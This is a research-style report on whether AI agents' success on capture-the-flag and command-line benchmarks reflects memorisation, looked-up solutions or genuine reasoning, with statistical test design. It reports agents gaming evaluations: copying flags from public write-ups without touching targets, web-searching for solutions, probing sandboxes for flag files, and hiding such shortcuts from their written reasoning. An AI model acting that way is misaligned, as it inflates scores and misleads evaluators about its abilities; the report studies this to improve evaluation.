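A simple keyword detector built by Milner and colleagues did very badly by comparison. It found the command that first produced the flag and classified the recovery by the words in that command. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, was 0.28 out of 1.

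The detector raised an alarm on about 83 of the 286 flags without an executed attack (29.0%) and about 217 of the 770 with one (28.2%). About 28% of its 300 alarms were therefore correct, compared with 27% expected from random alarms.

The keywords fail because the same command can serve different purposes. `strings ./binary`, which prints the readable text in a program, may begin a proper analysis or display an exposed flag. Summaries of whole runs were only slightly better. Given a randomly chosen pair of runs, one supported and one unsupported, the best single measure ranked them correctly 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

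### Two flags from unreachable targets

In one InterCode-CTF challenge, the agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had to download a program and find out how to make it print a help message containing the flag. It worked out what the program should do, but every download failed because its machine could not find the server. It searched the local files and found only empty ones. It then called the challenge "well-known" and wrote the correct flag. Nothing it had run could have revealed the flag, so the trace is very strong evidence of verbatim recall.

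Claude Opus 4.8 had the same trouble with a Cybench web challenge. It could not reach the target and found no copy on the local network, so it read the organisers' write-up in their public GitHub repository. The write-up explained how to recover the flag from an old version of the site's files and also printed the flag. Opus submitted the printed flag without carrying out any of the procedure.

Both runs counted as successes under ordinary scoring, although neither agent had touched its target. They also raise a doubt about the Cybench results. An agent that cannot reach its target can only get the flag from somewhere else. If many Cybench targets were unreachable, this would lower the recovery rate and raise the unsupported share, which is the pattern in the table. Evaluators should confirm that the target works before they interpret either number.

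### When the agent has a search tool

Models look up solutions far more often when an evaluator gives them a way to do so, as in *CTFusion*'s web-search experiment. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with web search on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. With no instruction against searching for solutions, the models passed 210 tasks, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved what the researchers call cheating. Nearly all of the cheating was web search, and the rest was probing, such as looking for flag files in the agent's own sandbox.

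The audit of each trace had four stages. A language model read the trace, a program searched it for suspicious patterns, the model reconsidered any disagreement between the two, and a person settled what remained. The program was necessary because the model tended to miss evidence deep in traces of more than 100 messages. Keywords are useful for finding such evidence because a search for a competition's name together with "writeup" is probably an attempt to find a published solution.

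The 37.1% is not directly comparable with the eight lookups in CTF-ABACUS. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search for a solution, even if it found nothing and the agent then solved the challenge properly. CTF-ABACUS counted a lookup only if the flag came from an outside source.

This broader definition also weakens the claim that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two of them without cheating. But when the prompt told it to solve the challenges legitimately and not to search for solutions, it passed nine without cheating. With the same instructions, Opus 4.8 went from eight passes without cheating to 20. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues warn that differences of up to four tasks may be due to chance, but both increases are larger than that. The models could evidently solve many of the tasks whose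 answers they had looked up, so a shortcut in a trace is not evidence that the agent lacked the ability to solve the task.

A stricter prompt with a threat of automatic failure reduced the number of passes obtained by cheating to 11. Eight models still had at least one, so an instruction is a poor substitute for cutting off access. Kouremetis and colleagues all work for dreadnode, a security company, but other evaluators also recommend isolating the environment.

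### What an executed solution proves

A trace can show that an agent did the work, but usually not that it worked out what to do. On a challenge that hides its flag with a single secret byte, one agent may read the program, recognise the weakness and write a script that tries every byte. Another may remember a write-up of the challenge, read the program anyway and write the same script. Their traces could be identical, and CTF-ABACUS would label both as genuine solves.

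All four benchmarks in the study are public, and many of their challenges have write-ups. The 770 execution-backed flags show that agents can carry out complete solutions on real targets, which matters for judging what they could do in practice, but nobody knows how many of those solutions the models had seen before. Only nine flags came straight from memory, but a model can reproduce a memorised solution even if it can't reproduce the flag itself.

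*Automation-Exploit* (2026) describes an agent that got past a login on a public practice machine by trying a list of candidate words drawn from its pre-trained knowledge. An auditor who looked only for a successful attack would count this as a solve, even though the agent had not discovered the decisive detail on the machine.

An auditor can sometimes detect such borrowing in the trace by comparing each command with everything the agent had seen up to that point. If a command contains an unusual password, file path or number that the agent had not seen during the task and could not have calculated, the agent probably remembered it from training. General knowledge, such as the name of a common tool or a default directory, should not count. This check finds remembered details but misses remembered techniques, because they don't add unusual strings to the commands.

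*CyberBinGym* (2026) places a new secret flag in every instance of a task and also checks how the agent obtained it. A flag recalled from memory or copied from a write-up is therefore wrong, so a correct flag has to come from that instance unless the agent guessed it. The agent may still have found the flag exposed or followed a method it remembered.

A trace is more informative when the evaluator also changes a value in the task. An agent that tries the old value before it reads the program has probably recalled it. Several runs are better than one because a single wrong first attempt may be an ordinary mistake.

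### Why written reasoning may not reveal the source

Auditors can't depend on a model to write down that it remembered the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro came close when it called the challenge well known. But in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models often took forbidden shortcuts in its cyber evaluations without mentioning them in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step where it took a shortcut. When asked afterwards, models described their shortcuts as wrong less than half the time.

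These shortcuts were visible in the commands, but a model can give a remembered answer without running any command, and may write a convincing derivation for it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, tested this by training open models to give a particular wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they had previously answered correctly. Some models then wrote reasoning that appeared to derive the planted answer. Larger models did this less than smaller ones, and models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) did it less than models trained to imitate another model's output.

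Reasoning can also hide memorisation when both lead to the right answer. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) took mathematics questions from two models' training data and made copies with new numbers and wording. The models did about equally well on originals and copies when they wrote out their reasoning in full. When they had to answer immediately, Qwen2.5-Math got 49.3% of the originals right on one set, but only 31.3% of the copies. On questions published after its training, it got 23.3% of the originals and 22.2% of the copies right, so the larger gap was not simply due to the copies being harder. This test is difficult to apply to CTFs, because an agent cannot usually solve one in a single immediate answer, but the result shows why fluent reasoning is weak evidence that a model needed it.

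However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint that influenced the answer. Faithfulness is also difficult to measure. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automated methods applied to the same outputs put the share of faithful reasoning at 69.7% and 82.6%.

Reviewers relied on this kind of evidence to classify 115 flags as derived. They can check whether the written steps lead from the challenge material to the flag, which makes a derivation much more credible than a bare assertion. But a model that remembered the flag could also have written a valid derivation. If all 115 had come from memory, recalled flags would make up 11.7% of all recoveries instead of 0.9%. The true share is probably much closer to 0.9%, since many CTF flags require only a short decoding that a capable model can do without a tool. The trace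 alone cannot separate the two cases, though measurements of a model's internal activity might help.

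## Controlling the training data and examining the model's internals

An agent that works out a solution can leave the same trace as one that remembers it. Researchers who control the training data can distinguish the two by comparing a model trained on a chosen set of examples with one trained without them. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also look for signs of recall in its internal activity.

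### The effect of an example

The effect of a set of training examples *S* on a test item *i* is

Δ(*i*, *S*) = P(success on *i* | trained with *S*) − P(success on *i* | trained without *S*).

Researchers need several training runs with *S* and several without it, because chance affects every run. The models trained without *S* should get an equal number of other examples, so that both groups get the same amount of training. This is the strongest causal test of memorisation, because the test items stay the same and only the training examples differ.

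The meaning of a gain depends on how the test item relates to *S*:

| Test item | What a gain suggests |
|---|---|
| An item in *S* | The model may have memorised the answer |
| A semantic duplicate of an item in *S* | The model has learned more than the wording |
| Another item from the same benchmark | The model has learned something the benchmark's items have in common |
| An unrelated task | The model has gained a broader ability |

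A model that gains 30 points on the items in *S* and nothing on the benchmark's other items has memorised the items in *S*. If it gains 30 points across the whole benchmark but nothing elsewhere, it has learned how to do that benchmark.

### Semantic duplicates in a public training set

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured most of these gains in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call training on semantic duplicates of test items "soft contamination". They define duplicates broadly to include any training example from which a model could learn enough to solve the test item, even if the example poses a harder problem.

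The researchers first searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. The search covered a 1% sample of the general training text and all the data from the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions, about 260 GB in total. A program used embeddings to find the training texts closest to each test item. For two programming benchmarks, a Gemini model then judged up to 100 close matches per item in each of five datasets, and a stronger Gemini model reviewed the pairs the first accepted.

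Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. The best single ordinary filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because the judge missed some duplicates and the search did not cover everything, but false positives would inflate the figures. A human check of 190 pairs found that the first judge had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. The second review should have removed many of these errors, but if even 0.3% of non-duplicates got through, checking 500 pairs per problem would give about 78% of problems at least one false duplicate. For CodeForces, it is safer to rely on the 28.4%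 of problems whose closest match was a duplicate. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the close matches were duplicates, far more than the error rate could produce.

In Olmo's training data, the researchers also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this. The researchers found no duplicates from MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning problems such as murder mysteries.

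### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues then split three benchmarks in half and further trained Olmo 3 on one half of each, using either the original items or semantic duplicates they had generated. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning for the training answers. The researchers tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a separate control benchmark meant to require similar skills. As another comparison, they trained it on texts from the corpus that resembled the test items without duplicating them.

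The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures before training are a single average for both halves.

| Benchmark and control | Training examples | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, with TrueDetective | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | Similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic, with ARC-Challenge | None | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
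| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates (paraphrases) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP, with HumanEval | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact copies of MBPP produced a gain of 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the unseen half, as one would expect from memorisation. On MuSR, the model gained over 20 points on both halves, so it had learned something that also worked on mysteries it had not seen. The results on ZebraLogic are harder to interpret because Olmo had already trained on about half of the items. Some semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles lowered accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the clues, replaced the categories and paraphrased the text, accuracy fell to about 28% on both halves.

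### A more realistic amount

Real training data contains far fewer duplicates than these experiments used, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a natural rate from MBPP. Since 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, about 4 in every 10,000 training examples should duplicate a given item.

They trained three base models, which had not been taught to follow instructions, on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second version of the data, they replaced 500 examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR items, four for each item. In a third, they replaced 500 examples with exact copies instead. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data. Some figures are calculated from the published differences.

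| Model | Unseen items, no duplicates | Unseen items, semantic duplicates | Unseen items, exact copies | Gain on seen items from semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 | 16.9 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 13.2 points |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 15.3 points |

The gains of 10 to 11 points on unseen items are statistically significant in all three models, though Olmo's is the least certain (*p* = 0.037). There was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

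The experiment is a good test of cause and effect, but the amount of duplication may not be realistic. If 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicated each of the 427 tasks in the cleaned version of MBPP, about 17% of all training examples would be MBPP duplicates, unless many examples duplicated several tasks at once. An earlier version of the paper put the frequency of semantic duplicates at no more than one in a million text segments. The researchers also applied the MBPP rate to MuSR, which had no duplicates in the corpus. MBPP's simple exercises probably have many more natural duplicates than MuSR's long, specially generated stories.

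### Between memorisation and broad ability

Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR pattern "shallow generalization". A model that improves on unseen items has not simply memorised the answers, but if it doesn't improve on related benchmarks, its general reasoning has not improved. On this view, a benchmark score can rise partly because the model has trained on material like the test. On MuSR, the model may have learned how the generated mysteries present each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, which would be a form of template recall.

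The experiments do not establish a lack of transfer. Olmo scored close to chance on TrueDetective before and after training, so a moderate improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Only HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, was a suitable control, and accuracy on it rose by 11.7 points after training on MBPP duplicates, more than on MBPP itself. Treating the scores as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 22 points for the HumanEval gain, so there was probably some transfer, though its size is uncertain.

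The researchers also claim that duplication, rather than similarity of topic, drives the gains. Duplication can't fully explain the gains on the unseen half, because the training examples were not duplicates of those items but other problems of the same kind, with worked solutions from a stronger model. The comparison texts were often much less similar. For MuSR, the closest ones had a similarity of only about 0.4 out of a maximum of 1. A fairer comparison would use newly generated mysteries that duplicate no test item.

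Spiesberger and colleagues also discuss the more basic objection that a developer may reasonably aim to cover every common task in training, so that the model is useful even if it generalises poorly beyond them. They accept this but argue that developers should then say so, since benchmark scores are supposed to measure performance on unseen problems. The objection is strong for a model that will only write everyday shell commands, but much weaker for a security agent that will encounter systems nobody has written about.

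### Holding out commands

Researchers can apply the same method to shell commands by choosing what to leave out of the training data. A random division into training and test requests is not enough, because requests for files over 10 MB and over 20 MB could end up on different sides. The following divisions are more informative:

| Lines removed from training | Test requests | What success suggests |
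|---|---|---|
| A random sample | Similar requests | The model can reuse a pattern with new details |
| Every line with `-mtime` | Requests that need `-mtime`, with a manual | It can use a new option of a familiar command |
| Every line with `find` | Requests that need `find`, with a manual | It can learn an unfamiliar command from its documentation |
| Every line that joins `find` to `sort` | Requests that need both | It can combine familiar commands in a new way |

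The model needs the manual to find the name of a command or option missing from its training data, but not to form a new combination of commands and options it has already learned.

Suppose a model solves 55% of requests that combine `find` and `sort` before further training. After training on shell commands, it solves 80% if the data contained no such combinations and 88% if it did. The 25-point gain without the combinations is evidence of transfer from the rest of the training, and the additional 8 points are the effect of including them.

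Researchers also have to remove semantic duplicates. A filter that deletes every line with `-mtime` would leave `find . -mmin -1440`, which selects recent files by counting minutes instead of days. The model would still learn a way to answer the request from this command, even though it never sees `-mtime`. It could also learn one from scripts in other languages.

Removing lines from the further training data doesn't remove what a model learned earlier. Any large model's earlier training data will already contain many examples of `find` and `sort` used together. Researchers can train a small model from the start on filtered text, but such a model may be too weak to reason about commands. It takes less computation to invent a tool and control every example of it. The results would then be about how the model learns a new tool, which might not be how it learned `find`.

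### Training on successful CTF runs

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, tested whether practice on some CTFs helps with others. They took 658 challenges from a public archive covering competitions from 2011 to 2025 and had Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3 attempt them. The models solved 274. The researchers kept at most two successful traces per challenge, 486 in total, and used them to train three Qwen3 models.

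To get more successful traces, the researchers gave the models published write-ups for 150 of the challenges, with the flags removed. In a test on six models, these hints raised the average number of solves from 168 to 217. The researchers deleted the write-ups from the traces before training, but a trace can still follow the method in a deleted write-up.

They then tested the trained models on three other public benchmarks, giving these percentages of successful attempts:

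| Model | InterCode-CTF, before and after | NYU CTF Bench, before and after | Cybench, before and after | All tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 41.8 → 53.8 | 1.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 18.9 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 60.4 → 71.4 | 2.6 → 5.7 | 12.5 → 17.5 | 20.1 → 25.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 65.9 → 83.5 | 4.7 → 10.4 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 22.0 → 31.9 |

The largest model gained 9.9 points overall, or about 32 more solves in 323 tasks. Half of these came from InterCode-CTF, the easiest benchmark. On Cybench, the model solved about five more tasks out of 40. Scores generally rose as Zhuo and colleagues added traces, which is good evidence that the training caused the improvement.

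What the models learned is less clear. A few hundred traces could teach an agent to use its tools properly, keep trying after an error and submit flags in the right format. These habits help on any challenge, including an unfamiliar one. The traces could also teach standard solutions that recur in many competitions. To tell these effects apart, researchers could train another copy of the model on an equal number of successful traces from ordinary terminal work. If it improved as much on CTFs, most of the gain would come from better general habits.

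Results on the test sets do not show transfer to an unfamiliar environment, because the tests contain public challenges of the same general types as the training set. Zhuo and colleagues removed three training challenges that also appeared in the tests. Their published list still includes 18 from the 2017, 2020 and 2021 editions of CSAW, the competition that supplied NYU CTF Bench. The two models had solved nine of these. The largest model's gain on that benchmark was only about 11 tasks, so even a small overlap would matter. Before relying on this result, it would be worth comparing the training list with the benchmark challenge by challenge.

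The researchers also varied port numbers, file locations and flags between attempts, and added code that did nothing. Over four attempts, this raised the number of challenges that DeepSeek-V3 solved at least once from 156 to 217. The researchers attribute the gain to less overfitting, meaning less reliance on accidental details. But DeepSeek-V3 was not being trained in this experiment, so this explanation is unlikely. Another reason they give, that a new configuration can repair a faulty one, is more plausible.

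Training on a narrow set of tasks can also cause problems that don't show up in a benchmark score. For example, Engländer and colleagues found that models neglected visible solutions after training on AppWorld. A study of transfer should therefore include environments where the useful information is in a place it never appeared in the training tasks.

### A direction between recall and reasoning

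A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates at each layer. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to particular kinds of processing. Hong and colleagues looked for a direction that separates recall from reasoning.

They gave models two sets of questions. The reasoning set included school mathematics problems, and the memory set included factual questions such as the name of a capital city. GPT-4o sorted the questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad examination-style benchmark, into the two sets. At each layer *l*, the researchers recorded the activation **h** just before the model began its answer, and subtracted the average for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions:

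**r**<sup>(l)</sup> = mean of **h**<sup>(l)</sup> over reasoning questions − mean of **h**<sup>(l)</sup> over memory questions.

A question's position along this direction correlated strongly with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question required (rank correlation 0.84 for Llama 3 and 0.75 for Mistral). These correlations do not prove that the direction controls reasoning, since it might only reflect the type of question.

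To test its effect, the researchers changed the activations while the model was answering:

**h**′ = **h** + α**r**.

A positive α moves the activation towards the reasoning questions, and a negative α towards the memory questions. Hong and colleagues matched the sign to the type of question being tested and tuned the size of α on separate data. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the change.

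| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K, mathematics | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

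The direction therefore affects performance, but most of the large gains are on MMLU-Pro. The gains on GSM8K and PopQA are between 0.8 and 4.1 points. A change of the same size in a random direction would be a useful comparison.

Hong and colleagues also examined 184 questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and for which its activations were on the opposite side from GPT-4o's label. Moving the activations to the expected side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. This gain is less impressive than it sounds because the test included only questions with wrong answers, so any intervention that changed the answers would probably have made some of them correct.

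Their experiment with GSM-Symbolic is more relevant to memorisation. GSM-Symbolic contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details. When the researchers moved activations away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on these versions than on the original problems. A small change (α = −0.05) slightly raised accuracy on the originals. A model that had memorised some of the originals could produce this pattern, because it would have less need to reason about them. But this evidence is indirect, and the altered problems may simply be harder.

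Researchers could make the same comparison with shell commands, using ordinary `find` requests and a version with reversed signs. If moving the activations away from reasoning damaged performance only on the reversed version, the model would probably be answering the ordinary requests from memory. The test would need equally difficult controls and a model that does both tasks reliably enough for a drop to be visible.

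### Tracing wrong tokens to the training text

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation in written reasoning. Their method, STIM, compares a model's preferences with the frequency of phrases in its training text. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 because its training text is public and has a searchable index.

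For each token in the reasoning, STIM takes the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point. It then calculates the rank correlation between their probabilities and their frequency in three kinds of context:

- **Local:** how often each candidate follows the words immediately before it.
- **Mid-range:** how often it occurs together with influential words from the model's earlier reasoning.
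- **Long-range:** how often it occurs together with influential words from the question.

A score near 1 means the model's preferences closely follow the frequencies in the training text. In one example, the model had to count how many times "pitanga" appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, while the other two scores were 0.24 and 0.03. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, so the model may have continued a familiar phrase instead of counting.

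Li and colleagues tested performance on four general tasks: mathematics word problems, calculations, counting and capitalising book titles. They also tested unusual versions of these tasks, for example with numbers written in base 2. Accuracy was lower on the unusual versions, falling from 82.0% to 25.6% for word problems and from 89.8% to 39.3% for calculations. In each wrong answer, one model identified the first faulty step and GPT-4o identified the wrong tokens in that step.

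The local score was the highest of the three for 44% to 67% of the wrong tokens, depending on the task. The researchers describe local memorisation as driving these errors. That claim is too strong, because one of the three scores will nearly always be highest, even if all three are low, and nobody tested whether changing the training text would remove the errors.

Finding the wrong token in a faulty step is a better test of STIM. The token with the highest score was the wrong one 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token chosen at random. On word problems, the figures were 45.5% and 15.8%. STIM's scores therefore help show where an error might be, but the highest-scoring token is usually not the wrong one.

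On the ordinary mathematics tasks, correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones because the familiar continuation was often right, so a high score is not itself a sign of error. On the unusual versions, incorrect steps had higher scores. The same could happen with `find`. Instructions for deleting old log files often use `-mtime +7`, so a model that has just written `-mtime` may continue with `+7`. This is correct if the user wants files more than a week old, but wrong if they want files from the last week.

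Neither internal method has been shown to work on command-line or security tasks. Li and colleagues tested none, and the closest Hong and colleagues came was two programming benchmarks. Applying STIM to commands would require a model that can write them well enough and has a public, searchable training set. Researchers could then train a matched model without the lines containing `-mtime +7` and see whether it made the mistake less often.

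## Building a test for a narrow set of commands

Suppose a developer describes a model as competent with twelve file and text commands: `ls`, `find`, `cp`, `mv`, `wc`, `head`, `tail`, `cut`, `sort`, `uniq`, `tr` and `grep`. We cannot tell from a score on ordinary requests whether the model recalled its answers or reasoned them out, so the design below adds variants and controls. All the test results are invented.

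### The claim

"Competent" is too vague to test, but it can be replaced with two testable conditions. First, given a plain request and a manual, the model writes a working command. Second, when the manual reverses a rule, the model's success rate falls by at most 10 points more on these commands than on commands nobody has seen before. The evaluator has to choose the 10-point margin before seeing any results, because otherwise they could call almost any gap small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also fixes its margins in advance.

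NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. The developer's claim is about the second, since users will make requests that are not in the test. The test requests are therefore a sample, and the results need a margin of error. The twelve commands are not a sample, because they are the only commands the claim covers.

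The design has four kinds of variant, so it produces four gaps. If none of the changes had any effect, four independent tests at the 5% level would still give at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Holm's correction, which *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) applies across its models and measures, would require the smallest of the four p-values to be below 0.0125. The evaluator can avoid this stricter threshold by naming one main comparison in advance. Reversed rules are the best choice because they make the habitual answer wrong.

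### The items

The evaluator writes 25 request templates, three for `find` and two for each of the other commands, and fills in each one four ways to get 100 originals. Each original then gets four variants. For example, `stock.csv` lists an item, its shelf and its count on each line, and the request is to sort the list by count, largest first. The correct answers are:

```
original           sort -t, -k3 -n -r stock.csv
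new values         sort -t: -k5 -n -r depots.txt
new combination    sort -t, -k3 -n -r stock.csv | head -n 5 | cut -d, -f2 | sort -u | wc -l
renamed            order -s, -c3 -m -d stock.csv
reversed rule      sort -t, -k3 -n stock.csv

control            tarn -b% -p3 -w -r notes.txt
control, reversed  tarn -b% -p3 -w notes.txt
```

The new combination counts the shelves that hold the five most plentiful items. Under the reversed rule in the manual, `sort` puts the largest number first and `-r` puts the smallest first, so a model that adds `-r` from habit gets the list in the wrong order.

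The last two lines use `tarn`, a command the evaluator invented. It cuts a file into blocks at a chosen mark and orders them by the number of words in a chosen line, shortest first unless the user adds `-r`. The reversed version starts with the longest. No model can have learned `tarn` in training, provided the evaluator keeps it offline. But people and models may default to smallest first with any sorting tool, so a manual that says otherwise may cause errors. The control measures this general difficulty so that the evaluator does not mistake it for a habit specific to `sort`.

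The evaluator needs twelve such commands, with 100 originals and the same four kinds of variant. Controls should match the familiar items in number of options, length of manual and kind of change. Judging difficulty by eye is not enough, because when NIST used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of questions in one science benchmark, its estimates correlated only weakly with the difficulty the question writers had assigned.

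The model gets the relevant manual pages with every item, including the original items. It writes one command without running anything, and the evaluator runs that command in a fresh copy of the test directory. A short check in a separate conversation tests whether the model understands a reversed rule.

### Checking that the items work

If a variant has no correct answer, a model's failure on it would look like a failure of reasoning. The evaluator therefore runs the reference command on every item and confirms that it passes. Honarvar and colleagues found a bug in one of InterCode-CTF's published reference solutions. A second person should also answer each item using only the request and the manual, since a reference command can work even when the manual omits something the solver needs.

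The test has to reject certain wrong answers. The most important is the answer to the original item, which the evaluator runs on each variant of that item. This is equivalent to testing a program that has memorised every original and understands nothing. If the original answer passes a reversed item, perhaps because the test file has only one line, that item cannot show whether a model is answering from habit. The test should also reject near misses, such as `sort` without `-n`, which compares numbers as text and puts 100 before 20. On renamed and reversed items, the evaluator has to remove the ordinary programs and their manuals, as well as Python and similar tools, so that an answer cannot bypass the changed command.

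### A 12-point gap

Suppose the model attempts the 100 originals and their reversed versions once each, with these invented results:

| | Variant solved | Variant not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 62 | 18 |
| Original not solved | 6 | 14 |

The model solves 80 originals and 68 variants. If *b* is the number of pairs solved only as originals, *c* the number solved only as variants and *n* the number of pairs, the variant gap is

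*G* = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = (18 − 6)/100 = 12 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the evaluator can use McNemar's exact test, which *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses to compare original and reworded questions. Only the 24 pairs with different results matter. If reversing the rule made no difference, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour the original as the variant, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is

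*p* = 2 × [C(24, 0) + C(24, 1) + … + C(24, 6)]/2<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.023.

This is below 0.05, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The result would not have stayed significant after Holm's correction if the evaluator had given all four comparisons equal status.

An evaluator who ignored the pairing would compare 80 out of 100 with 68 out of 100, as if the two scores came from unrelated tasks. The difference is still 12 points, but the p-value rises to about 0.05. The unpaired test is weaker because it treats differences in difficulty between requests as noise. A hard request tends to be hard in both forms, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of that shared difficulty. The standard error falls from 6.1 points without pairing to 4.7 with it:

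SE(*G*) = √[ ((*b* + *c*)/*n* − *G*²)/*n* ] = √[ (0.24 − 0.0144)/100 ] ≈ 0.047.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 21 points. If results on the two forms were unrelated, pairing would not narrow this interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one model on two forms of a task.

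The formula relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained a single model's true score only 92.5% of the time. For paired results, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) combines the exact test with Robert Newcombe's interval. Newcombe's method gives about 2 to 21 points here, so the approximation introduces little error in this case, but it introduces much more when scores are close to 0% or 100%.

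### Subtracting the difficulty

Suppose the model also solves 80% of the control commands under their first manual and 73% after the reversal. With *O* for success on originals, *V* for success on variants, F for familiar commands and C for controls, the difference between the gaps is

*D* = (*O*<sub>F</sub> − *V*<sub>F</sub>) − (*O*<sub>C</sub> − *V*<sub>C</sub>) = (80 − 68) − (80 − 73) = 5 points.

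If the control pairs split into 65 solved in both forms, 15 only as originals, 8 only as variants and 12 in neither, their gap also has a standard error of about 4.7 points. For two independent sets of pairs, the standard error of the difference is

SE(*D*) = √[ SE(*G*<sub>F</sub>)² + SE(*G*<sub>C</sub>)² ] ≈ 6.7 points.

The 95% interval for *D* therefore runs from −8 to 18 points, so the test is inconclusive. The interval includes zero, so there may be no extra drop on the familiar commands. It also extends well past the 10-point margin, so the evaluator cannot say that the claim has passed.

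The relevant comparison is between the two gaps, and their difference has a p-value of about 0.46. Testing each gap separately could mislead an evaluator. The familiar gap has a p-value of 0.023 and the control gap has one of about 0.21, so the evaluator might conclude that reversal harms performance on familiar commands but not on invented ones, and wrongly infer memorisation.

If a larger test confirmed the 5-point difference, it would be reasonable to conclude that reversed rules cause more trouble on familiar commands, probably because of habits learned in training. This would not show that the model memorised 5% of its answers, because a model that recalled every original could still work out most of the variants and show only a small gap. The difference could also arise because the model treats an unusual rule for `sort` as a misprint but accepts any rule for `tarn`. The control gap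 of 7 points may also be partly due to training, since the expectation that lists start with the smallest value must have been learned.

The model's 68% success rate on the reversed items may be more useful to the developer than either gap, because a model that relied entirely on the usual rule would have scored zero on them.

### Repeated runs

A model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. In a retest in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 deliberately flawed problems on the first run and eight on the second, but its verdicts matched on only 11. If each form is run only once, many pairs can therefore have different results even when the change to the task has no effect, and this noise widens the interval around the gap.

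*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. Over ten passes through the 500 tasks with the same model and agent system, the score per pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero did not remove the variation. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can change the model's behaviour and even increase the variation between questions.

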